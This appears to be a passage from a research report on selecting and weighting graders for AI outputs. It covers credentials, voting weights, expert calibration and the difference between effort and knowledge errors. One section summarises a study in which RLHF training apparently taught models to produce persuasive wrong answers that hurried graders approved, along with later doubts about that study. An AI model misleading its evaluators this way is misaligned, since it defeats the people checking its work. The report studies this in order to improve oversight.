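The two reviews may differ partly because they included different kinds of outcome. In the earlier one, 55 of the 62 evaluations tested doctors' knowledge or whether they followed current standards, and doctors who had trained more recently did better in all twelve tests of knowledge. The later review also covered outcomes such as safety, and more experienced doctors tended to provide safer care, particularly in surgery. Both reviews counted evaluations without weighting them by size, so a study of 21 doctors could count as much as one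 of several thousand.

Evidence on patient outcomes is also mixed. One of the strongest studies that Choudhry and colleagues found covered 39,007 heart attack patients treated by 4,546 doctors. Mortality rose by an estimated 0.5 per cent for each year since the doctor had graduated, but the margin of error just includes zero. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies with 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, though the difference was often not significant. In the few studies of non-surgical care, younger doctors' patients tended to do better.

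These studies can't isolate the effect of experience. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* explains that an older doctor may at the same time have a weaker memory, outdated training, a narrower specialty and experience with more patients. The number of patients a doctor sees may matter more than the number of years. MDLinx's *Are older doctors wiser?* describes a Harvard study in which older doctors' patients died at higher rates, except when the doctors treated many patients. Years of experience had no reliable link with accuracy among the general practitioners whose diagnoses Blanchard and colleagues pooled.

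One survey asked 1,211 cardiologists, internists and family doctors which treatments improve survival after a heart attack. According to Choudhry and colleagues, specialists knew more than generalists, but after adjusting for specialty, doctors under 40 knew more than older ones. The older doctors were also more likely to believe in treatments that trials had since discredited. An evaluator with no other information should therefore prefer a recently trained specialist to a veteran when an AI answer depends on current guidelines.

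### Reputation among colleagues

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether colleagues know who is good even when a CV doesn't show it. It studied 123 people in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. They ranged from relative novices to people with up to 50 years of experience. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on questions about their field. Each group then answered five to ten questions with known numerical answers, discussed its estimates and answered again.

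Participants broadly agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94. This was true even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. People with more years of experience received higher ratings in all six workshops.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Correlations between people's ratings and their accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, and none was statistically significant. A positive correlation means that higher-rated people were more accurate.

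However, the results don't rule out a modest relationship. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 in both rounds. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.4 to 0.55 to be statistically significant. Five to ten questions also give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy.

Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average answer after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the answers its most highly regarded member had given beforehand. This comparison favours the group, because discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop. A fairer test would have compared both at the same stage.

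### Why credentials seem to matter so little

Most of these studies compared qualified people with one another, which makes credentials look less useful than they are. This statistical effect is called *restriction of range*.

Suppose that equal numbers of people at five levels of training grade answers about drug doses. People with no medical training are right 53 per cent of the time on average, first-year nursing students 61, nurses 69, general doctors 77 and neurologists 85. Individuals at each level vary around their average with a standard deviation of 8 points. In this invented example, the correlation between training and accuracy is

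$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between levels}}{\text{variance between levels}+\text{variance within levels}}}.$$

The variance within levels is always 64. The variance between levels is 128 for all five, but only 16 for general doctors and neurologists.

| People in the study | Correlation between training and accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five levels | 0.82 |
| Nurses, general doctors and neurologists | 0.63 |
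| General doctors and neurologists | 0.45 |
| Neurologists only | cannot be calculated |

Each step in training adds 8 points, so training matters as much at the top as at the bottom. The correlation between training and accuracy falls because leaving out the less trained people removes most of the differences due to training, while the differences between people with the same training remain. If the researchers also measured each person's accuracy with only ten yes-or-no questions, luck would reduce the correlation among general doctors and neurologists further, from 0.45 to about 0.27.

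An evaluator can still use the credential, but how much it helps depends on who else could do the grading. If accuracy at each level of training follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen neurologist would be more accurate than a randomly chosen general doctor about 76 per cent of the time, and more accurate than someone with no medical training more than 99 per cent of the time.

The results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament fit this pattern. Superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well, and members of the public did far worse than either.

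How an evaluator recruits graders can weaken the correlation further. If a panel admits anyone with either a specialist certificate or a very high test score, every member without a certificate has a very high score. The certificate holders may then look like the weaker graders, even if certificate holders in general are more accurate.

Restriction of range doesn't fully explain these results. It can shrink a positive correlation towards zero, but it can't by itself make the correlation negative, as it was in most of the evaluations that Choudhry and colleagues collected. Burgman and colleagues' participants also varied in experience, so one might have expected their reputations to predict accuracy better than they did.

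### Does doing the work well mean judging it well?

A credential is useful in grading only if the holder's work has taught her to make the judgment the grading requires. The table applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions to some common cases. Its entries are inferences about feedback, not measurements of graders' performance.

| What the grader has to judge | Feedback that professionals usually get on such judgments |
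|---|---|
| Whether a program does what the user asked | Fast and clear, from running it |
| Whether a program is secure | Slow, since an attacker may find a weakness years later or never |
| Whether a proof is valid | Fairly clear, since others can check each step |
| Whether a drug dose is safe | Fast from a reference work, but slow and patchy from patients |
| Whether a shortlist contains the best job applicants | Little, since nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done |
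| Whether a forecast for ten years' time is sound | None for ten years |

The two rows about programs show why a single credential may not be enough. An experienced programmer has seen thousands of programs fail to run, but may never have learned that one of her own was insecure. She could be excellent at judging whether code works but mediocre at judging whether it is secure.

Judging an answer can be easier than producing it. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker grandmasters couldn't have found a champion's move themselves but could see why it was good when someone led them through it. They also describe a puzzle that asks for a word connected with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", but everyone can see that it fits. A moderately qualified grader may be able to confirm a correct AI answer that he couldn't have written, if the answer makes clear why it is right.

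A wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half the students tested at Harvard, MIT and Princeton said the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They could have found the mistake by adding the two prices, but the answer felt right and many didn't check it.

Professionals also sometimes apply their knowledge to tasks it doesn't suit. Kahneman and Klein note that financial analysts may be good at judging whether a firm will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a neurologist may prescribe lamotrigine safely every week but have little practice finding the one wrong sentence in a fluent page someone else wrote.

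Medical education researchers treat assessing other people's work as a skill in its own right. For *Expertise in performance assessment*, Berendonk, Stalmeijer and Schuwirth (2012) interviewed 17 medical teachers to learn what makes someone good at assessing trainees. But interviews can't show how accurate the teachers were, or whether the best doctors among them were also the best assessors.

Grading experience doesn't necessarily make people more accurate either. A neurologist may find out that a drug she prescribed caused a rash, but she will seldom hear what happened after she approved a faulty AI answer, so she could grade for years without improving. An evaluator can supply the missing feedback by including some answers with known faults and telling graders which faults they missed.

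Asking graders how sure they are is a poor way to find out who is accurate. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would do. The training school's results showed that his unit's predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. A grader's readiness to say that a question is outside her field is a better sign. Kahneman and Klein found this habit among engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes.

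### When a credential is enough

A credential is a useful screen when a task needs knowledge that nearly everyone with the credential has and few other people do. An evaluator who needs someone to check epilepsy drug doses can reasonably exclude people with no medical training without testing them. The credential should match the task closely, so a certificate in neurology is more useful here than a medical degree.

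A credential is also more informative when its holder must keep passing tests. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists who were taking their certifying board's continuing test of clinical knowledge. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were less likely to receive any of 25 services of little medical value. Differences in patients and workplaces may explain part of this result, but it suggests a current test score reflects something about how doctors practise.

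Credentials are much less useful for choosing among people who all have them. In the invented example, the best of five general doctors would be right about 86 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than a typical neurologist. But the evaluator could identify that doctor only by testing all five.

Testing is also necessary when a profession gives its members little feedback, because a long career may not have exposed their mistakes. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony of eleven expert witnesses in an Australian court case. Only three had provided information about their tested ability, including a bloodstain analyst who had completed written and practical assessments. After classifying bloodstains in the witness box, the analyst conceded that some earlier classifications in the case had been wrong.

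Test items should be about as difficult as the real work. Spence and Brucks, in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, argue that experts' advantage over novices is greatest on moderately structured problems and smallest on very structured or very unstructured ones. If an evaluator tested neurologists and nurses only on standard doses, both groups might score nearly full marks, and hiring neurologists would seem a waste of money. The difference between the groups would show up only on answers like the lamotrigine schedule, where the standard dose is wrong.

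## How can the most accurate graders be found and weighted?

An evaluator can test many applicants, then keep the most accurate or give their verdicts more weight, instead of relying on one proven expert or treating all applicants equally.

### Votes in proportion to skill

If the evaluator already knows how accurate each grader is, the best weights follow from a formula. Berend and Kontorovich credit it to Nitzan and Paroush, who proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors when graders err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A grader who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

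$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the answer with the larger total wins. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that the grader is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition.

An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a grader who is right 70 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.85. Three such graders can overrule the expert if they all disagree with her, because their weights add up to 2.54, but two can't, because theirs add up to only 1.69.

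Hiring two of these graders to sit with the expert would therefore waste money, because the weighted panel would follow her on every answer. With three, the weighted panel is right 91.0 per cent of the time, only one percentage point better than the expert alone. If all four had equal votes, with a coin toss for ties, they would be right 84.7 per cent of the time, so the main benefit of the weights is that they stop the other graders from making the panel less accurate than the expert.

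A grader who is right 50 per cent of the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40 per cent of the time gets a negative weight, so a rating of "safe" from that grader counts as evidence for "unsafe".

The weights also need adjusting when faults are rare. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every grader has the same error rate, a plain majority is the most accurate rule only when the share of faulty answers lies between that error rate and 100 per cent minus that rate. If graders are wrong 30 per cent of the time, for example, between 30 and 70 per cent of the answers would have to be faulty. If only 5 per cent are faulty, a panel of three such graders would make the fewest mistakes by passing every answer, even those that all three fail, though it would then miss every fault.

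Anyone weighting graders has to estimate each one's accuracy from a test, and a short test can produce absurd weights. Someone who gets ten items out of ten right has an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent and an infinite weight. For very short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a less extreme weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, although it gives outstanding experts too little weight. Another solution is to start with an assumption about how skill varies among graders. If every level of accuracy seems equally likely at first, this amounts to adding one right and one wrong answer to each person's record. Ten out of ten becomes eleven out of twelve, which gives a weight of 2.40.

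### How long should the test be?

*Screening items* are items with known answers that an evaluator uses to decide which graders to keep. When there are only a few, a grader can easily look skilled by luck. If twelve graders each answer correctly 70 per cent of the time, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one scores nine or more on a ten-item test.

Suppose fifty people apply. Five would be right 90 per cent of the time and the other 45 would be right 70 per cent of the time, but the evaluator doesn't know who is who. She keeps everyone who scores at least 85 per cent.

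| Screening items | Score needed | Strong graders who pass, of 5 | Ordinary graders who pass, of 45 | Share of those kept who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 35% |
| 20 | 17 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 47% |
| 50 | 43 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 93% |
| 100 | 85 | 4.8 | under 0.1 | over 99% |

A ten-item test raises the share of strong graders above the one in ten among applicants, but most people who pass are still ordinary graders, so the top scorer can't be assumed to be an elite expert. A fifty-item test separates strong graders from ordinary ones well, but it requires 2,500 verdicts on answers that somebody has already checked.

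The test also needs enough faulty answers. If a fifty-item test contains five, only those five show how well a grader catches faults. A grader who catches 70 per cent of faults would find all five about one time in six.

### Averaging the top few

After ranking graders, an evaluator must decide how many to keep. *The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) recommends averaging the estimates of about five knowledgeable judges. These averages were accurate across a wide range of conditions in simulations and 90 existing data sets.

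Five graders can be enough because averaging five equally good, independent estimates removes 80 per cent of the random part of their squared error, while another five remove only a further 10 per cent. If the next five people are noticeably worse than the first five, adding them will probably make the average less accurate. Five is also safer than one, because a grader selected for a lucky score has only a fifth of the weight. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, describes the approach as a balance between the benefit of combining more information and the harm of including less accurate judgments.

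The best test of selecting graders for work like AI grading is another study of skin lesions, *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation using training performance* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024). In it, 315 people used a phone app to sort photographs into seven categories. More than half were medical students, and nearly two-thirds had no experience of dermatology. Three-quarters of the photographs were training items, and the app showed the correct answer after each one. The rest came from a set of 1,511 test photographs, each labeled 21 to 25 times. The researchers then chose or weighted people by their training scores alone.

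| Whose labels counted | Test photographs in the right category |
|---|---|
| One person at random | 56.9% |
| One dermatologist (from an earlier study) | 74.7% |
| Eight people at random, by vote | 74.9% |
| The person with the best training score | 78.0% |
| Everyone, by vote | 78.2% |
| Everyone, weighted by training score | 79.6% |
| The seven with the best training scores, by vote | 80.3% |

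"The person with the best training score" means the best scorer among the two dozen or so people who happened to label that photograph. That person alone was about as accurate as the whole group, so testing graders first could save an evaluator most of the cost of labelling. But the top scorer did worse than the group on the rarer conditions. When Hasan and colleagues weighted all seven categories equally, the top scorer's accuracy was 69.0 per cent and the whole group's was 78.2 per cent. An evaluator who relies on one top grader may likewise get good average accuracy but miss unusual faults.

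Selecting seven people improved on the full vote by only two points, and this probably overstates the benefit, since the researchers chose that number by trying different group sizes on the test photographs. Weighting everyone by training score did nearly as well and didn't require guessing how many people to keep. The study didn't test a panel of dermatologists. One of its three authors works for the company that runs the app.

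Individual scores also don't show whether a grader's mistakes differ from everyone else's. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measures each judge's contribution by comparing the group's performance with and without that person. On nearly 200 current-events questions with 1,233 forecasters, giving weight only to people who improved the group's performance worked better than weighting everyone equally or by individual performance.

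### Cooke's classical model

Numerical estimates need a different test, because a good grader should also know how uncertain she is. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's *classical model*. Each expert answers the questions that matter and some *seed questions*, whose true answers the experts don't know but the evaluator has or will soon get. For every question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time.

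The calibration score measures whether those ranges are honest. Over many questions, 5 per cent of the true values should fall below an expert's ranges, 45 per cent in the lower part, 45 per cent in the upper part and 5 per cent above. If $p_i$ are these expected shares and $s_i$ the actual shares over $N$ seed questions, the score is

$$C=P\Big(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\Big),$$

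where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability of a record at least as poor as the expert's if her ranges were honest. An expert with one, four, five and zero of ten true values in the four regions scores 0.68. One with two, three, three and two scores 0.10, and one with four, two, one and three scores 0.0001.

The information score rewards narrow ranges, because a wide one, such as an estimate that between 1 and 99 per cent of a report's citations hold up, is seldom wrong but gives almost no information. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

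Calibration usually determines which experts get the most weight, because it varies so much between them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies in which panels of 4 to 21 experts answered between 7 and 17 seed questions. The best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation* (2018), also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate. With differences this large, about ten seed questions can be useful even though ten yes-or-no items are not, because it quickly becomes clear when an expert's ranges are far too narrow.

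Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, checked whether the differences between experts could be due to luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members and measured how much the resulting imaginary experts differed. The real experts differed far more than chance could explain.

Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 32 of the 33 studies, but that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. In a fairer comparison, which used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. After Cooke and colleagues added newer studies, performance weights won in 42 of 49.

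The weighted panels won because their ranges were much narrower, roughly half as wide in the original 33 studies. They weren't better calibrated. On the held-out questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights (a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5). Narrower ranges help someone who needs a precise estimate, but they aren't evidence that the panels were wrong less often. The weighted panels' advantage was much larger when the panel included at least one well-calibrated expert.

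Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen found them ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, while Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies and then no significant difference across 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time and used the others to predict it. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly increases that expert's weight in the panel's answer to it. The objection is reasonable, but Cooke devised the method he is defending, so a favourable result from researchers with no stake in it would be more convincing.

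Much of the benefit may come from asking experts for ranges. For one seed question, researchers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, but the middle of their combined ranges was close to 200, even with equal weights. Across the 49 studies, averaging middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Weighting therefore accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, so an evaluator with little time could start by asking for ranges and add weights later.

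### Estimating skill without known answers

Somebody has to establish the answers to screening items and seed questions, which may be as expensive as the grading itself. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate graders' accuracy from their verdicts alone. The method alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each grader's reliability.

Suppose five graders judge ten AI answers. On the first nine, A and B always vote with the majority, while C, D and E each dissent alone on a different three. On the tenth, A and B say "safe" and the other three say "unsafe". A simplified version of the method uses one accuracy figure for each grader.

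1. Treat the majority verdicts as correct for now. The tenth answer is "unsafe".
2. Score each grader against those verdicts. A and B get nine out of ten, and C, D and E get seven.
3. Convert the scores into log-odds weights and count the votes again. On the tenth answer, A and B have a combined weight of 4.39 and the other three have 2.54, so the verdict changes to "safe", with a probability of 86 per cent.
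4. Score the graders again, counting each verdict in proportion to its probability of being right. A and B rise to 98 per cent, and the others fall to 61.
5. Repeat until the figures settle. A and B end up close to 100 per cent and the others close to 60.

The full method also estimates how common each correct grade is and how often each grader errs when that grade is correct, so it can distinguish graders who pass faulty answers from those who fail sound ones.

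These extra figures become a problem when there are few items. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate a table of 25 entries for each grader. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested a simpler method on panels of five language models that rated summaries, dialogue and translations. It estimates one number for how closely each model's scores track quality, plus four cut-off points for how the model uses the scale. With all 1,600 news summaries, both methods raised the panel's correlation with human ratings from 0.52, for a simple average, to about 0.56. With only 50 summaries, Dawid and Skene's method reached 0.53, the same as a simple average, while Ahn's reached 0.55. On 50 translations, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the average.

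Weighting helped most when some models were much better than others, and made little difference when they were similarly good. The gains were modest. One model from outside the main panel, used alone, had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings of summaries. This was higher than the weighted panel of five, so finding one better grader could matter more than finding better weights.

Simple weights also did slightly better in Hasan and colleagues' results for people. Weighting each person by a single accuracy figure gave 79.6 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent when the weights reflected which conditions each person tended to confuse.

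An even simpler method is to keep the people who agree most with everyone else. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show why this can work. If two graders err independently and are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p$, they give the same yes-or-no verdict with probability

$$S_i=p_ip+(1-p_i)(1-p).$$

Agreement with other graders identifies accurate people only when the others are right more than half the time on average. For example, a grader who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with a colleague who is right 70 per cent of the time on 66 per cent of items, while a grader who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with that colleague on 58 per cent. If the colleague is right only 40 per cent of the time, the better grader will agree on 42 per cent of items and the weaker one on 46 per cent.

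Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate, using four sets of yes-or-no judgments with known answers. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, and 0.83 to 0.84 for 40 dermatologists, 90 forecasters and 99 people judging which of two cities was larger. Accurate people gave similar answers, while inaccurate people made many different mistakes. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify good performers, and nobody had to check the answers.

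### When the majority shares a mistake

Shared mistakes can mislead both methods, as they did when Berti-Equille ranked AI agents by agreement. Suppose the twelve graders from the lamotrigine example judge twenty AI answers about drug doses. Everyone correctly judges the fourteen straightforward answers. The other six are wrong because an exception to a standard schedule applies. Nine graders never learned the exceptions and pass all six, while the other three fail all six.

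| | True accuracy | Average agreement with the other eleven | Accuracy when scored against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 70% | 92% | 100% |
| Each of the three | 100% | 75% | 70% |

Both methods rank the graders in the wrong order. An evaluator who kept the people with the highest agreement would dismiss the only three who can find the faults. Dawid and Skene's method would treat those three as unreliable and prone to false alarms, and each round of reweighting would raise its estimated probability that the faulty answers are safe. With an ordinary vote, she could at least have noticed that a quarter of the panel objected.

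The methods fail here even though average accuracy is 77.5 per cent, well above one half. Kurvers and colleagues note that agreement can mislead when errors are more closely linked within some groups of people than others, though they saw no sign of this in their data. They also found that agreement failed to identify the people who were right when most were wrong, and they suggest the "surprisingly popular" method for those cases.

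The evaluator could detect the problem with a few test items whose answers are already known, as long as they cover the right kind of fault. On six items about exceptions to standard doses, the three would get every item right and the nine would get none right. But the correct answers would have to come from outside the panel, and the evaluator would have to suspect that such exceptions exist before she could write the test.

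## Do graders miss errors for lack of effort or lack of knowledge?

A screening test can show that nine of twelve graders miss every exception to a standard dosing schedule, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose two nurses pass the faulty lamotrigine answer. The first knows that valproate slows the breakdown of lamotrigine, but she is at the end of a long shift and skims the line that mentions it. She has made an *effort-limited error*, which she could have caught with more time or care. The second reads every line twice but has never heard of the interaction. He has made a *knowledge-limited error*, which he can't recognise however long he looks.

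### How many graders does it take?

If each grader has an independent chance $p$ of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of $n$ graders notices it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose every grader knows enough to recognise an error but has only a 50 per cent chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of four graders notices it is 94 per cent. If instead only 5 per cent of the available graders could recognise the error, the chance that a group of four includes one of them is 19 per cent, and raising that to 94 per cent would take about 54 graders.

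The result also depends on whether the evaluator acts when any grader flags an answer or only when most do. The table compares the two rules, assuming that each grader also wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound answers. A coin toss settles ties under the majority rule.

| Panel and rule | Catches an error that each grader has a 50% chance of noticing | Catches an error that 5% of graders can recognise | Flags a sound answer |
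|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Four, any flag counts | 94% | 19% | 34% |
| Four, majority rules | 50% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Twelve, any flag counts | over 99.9% | 46% | 72% |
| Twelve, majority rules | 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A majority vote doesn't help with the first error, because on average half the panel misses it, whatever the panel's size. It does harm with the second error, because when a panel of four happens to include one person who recognises the error, the other three outvote her.

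Flagging an answer whenever any one grader objects preserves her verdict, but also every false alarm. In a batch of 1,000 answers of which 50 are faulty, four graders would flag about 327 of the 950 sound ones. If a specialist charges $50 to check each flagged answer, the checks cost about $400 per fault found for faults of the first kind and about $1,800 for the second. A panel of 54 would flag nearly every sound answer, so hiring more graders is a poor substitute for knowledge.

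At the prices in the lamotrigine example, four moderately qualified graders cost as much as one neurologist. Suppose that she, like the graders, notices only half of the errors she could recognise, and that one flag is enough to catch an error. The four graders are then better value for errors that everyone could recognise, since together they catch 94 per cent and she catches 50 per cent. She is better value for errors that only 5 per cent of moderately qualified graders could recognise, since she still catches 50 per cent and the four graders catch at most 19 per cent.

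### Telling the two kinds apart

Verdicts from a single reading don't reveal which kind of error an evaluator is dealing with. If 30 per cent of graders catch a fault, perhaps all of them could have recognised it but most weren't attentive enough, or perhaps only 30 per cent had the knowledge. Let $k$ be the share of graders who could recognise the fault, and $a$ the chance that one of them notices it on any one reading. If each grader reads the answer $m$ times, and each reading gives a fresh chance to notice, the share who have caught the fault is

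$$k\,[1-(1-a)^m].$$

If everyone has the knowledge and $a$ is 0.3, that share rises from 30 per cent after one reading to 51 after two and 76 after four. If only 30 per cent have the knowledge and they always notice the fault, it stays at 30. The evaluator can therefore tell the two cases apart by asking the same people to grade the same answers again. Using four different graders once each would not distinguish them, because the chance that at least one catches the fault is 76 per cent in both cases.

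Other tests work on the same principle.

| Test | Result if effort was lacking | Result if knowledge was lacking | What can spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more time | Graders catch more faults | Little change | Graders use the time to look things up |
| Pay more for correct verdicts | Graders catch more faults | Little change | Graders become suspicious of everything |
| Provide search tools | Little change | Graders catch more, if they know what to search for | Nothing prompts them to search |
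| Have the same person regrade later | The person catches some missed faults | The person misses the same faults | The person remembers the first verdict |
| Point out the fault | The grader sees it at once | The grader can't judge it, or needs a source | The grader accepts whatever anyone points out |

The evaluator should also run each test on sound answers. If a bonus increases the number of sound answers graders flag by as much as the number of faulty ones, they have become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. The evaluator should also invent some of the faults she points out to graders. If a nurse accepts a real drug interaction and an imaginary one equally readily, he is deferring to her, and his agreement is no evidence of what he knows.

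Graders' behaviour can also suggest why they miss errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted misinformation in a model's replies. Users who relied too heavily on the model might scan a reply and copy all of it, while more careful users reviewed it and copied only the parts they needed. If the graders who miss a fault are mostly the ones who skim, the evaluator should try slowing them down before hiring specialists.

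Anyone who points out a fault to a grader should ask directly whether the criticism is right. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts agreed less with planted errors than with correct outputs 77 per cent of the time. But they rarely changed their own ratings, so those ratings alone would understate how often they recognised the errors.

Specialists also miss faults they can recognise when shown them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One accepted an AI reviewer's criticism as a major issue that no human reviewer had raised. Some survey respondents in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reported that AI reviews had caught technical mistakes that human reviewers overlooked, though others complained that the AI reviews contained factual errors and misreadings.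 If the human reviewers knew as much as the people who later accepted these points, they probably missed them for lack of time or attention.

In most real batches, graders miss some errors for lack of effort and others for lack of knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review programs into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught fewer bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues blame short reviews first, then missing knowledge of software libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs. The reviewers could decline tasks but did so only 4 per cent of the time, usually because the task was broken or not in English. An evaluator therefore can't rely on graders to decline work that is too hard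 for them.

### Half an hour and a search engine

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023, in effect tested whether time, incentives and search tools could make up for a lack of expertise. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the four-option questions to be "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34 per cent right. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65 per cent. One of the dataset's makers says in a post on the NYU website that the non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

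Random guessing would have given a score of 25 per cent. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, the non-experts knew about 12 per cent of the answers and the specialists about 53 per cent. Most of that gap remained despite time, money and search tools, which is strong evidence that the non-experts lacked knowledge. But the question writers had made the questions hard to answer by searching, and answering a question can be harder than checking someone else's answer. Non-specialists who grade ordinary AI outputs may therefore be at less of a disadvantage.

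The specialists' mistakes were partly due to carelessness. When they disagreed with the question's writer, they conceded or described a mistake of their own 25 per cent of the time, and counting those cases as agreement raises their score from 65 to 74 per cent. One physicist admitted to "a careless mistake" on a quantum computing question that itself contained a wrong formula, so a specialist who accepts a correction hasn't necessarily checked all of it.

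Models have since passed these scores. Researchers usually test them on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on it when the dataset came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now gives 96.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

Artificial Analysis lists the specialists' 65 per cent next to the model's score, but that figure covers all the questions the makers collected. The makers chose the Diamond questions partly because specialists had answered them correctly, so specialists would probably do better on that subset. The subset also can't show that a vote of non-experts fails, because it includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts got right, as Vals AI notes.

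### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied graders who had too little time. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually with a second model that predicts their approval. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They were shown the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it.

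Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. The share of wrong answers that graders approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one reading experiment and from 47 to 70 per cent in another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

More effort could have fixed the reading errors by definition, because the correct answers came from readers whose only advantage was having no time limit. But the graders weren't lazy. They earned more for correct verdicts, used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the graders wrote. Urging the graders to try harder would achieve little unless they also had more time.

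More graders wouldn't have helped either. In the first reading experiment, a majority vote of five graders would have approved 33 per cent of wrong answers before training and 77 per cent afterwards, if graders erred independently and every wrong answer were equally convincing.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* has since raised serious doubts about the training. In the reading task, the model received stories cut so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The second model, which scored its arguments, never saw the stories. The first model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In a rerun of one of the two reading experiments with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

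According to the post, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of their design. The rerun used no human graders. The original results are still evidence that hurried people approve persuasive wrong answers, but only weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

### Can a critique supply the missing knowledge?

An AI model could write a critique of the lamotrigine answer that points out the interaction, gives the correct starting dose and links to the prescribing instructions. The nurse who had never heard of the interaction could then check the claim in a minute or two, so he would need only ordinary care to catch an error he had missed for lack of knowledge.

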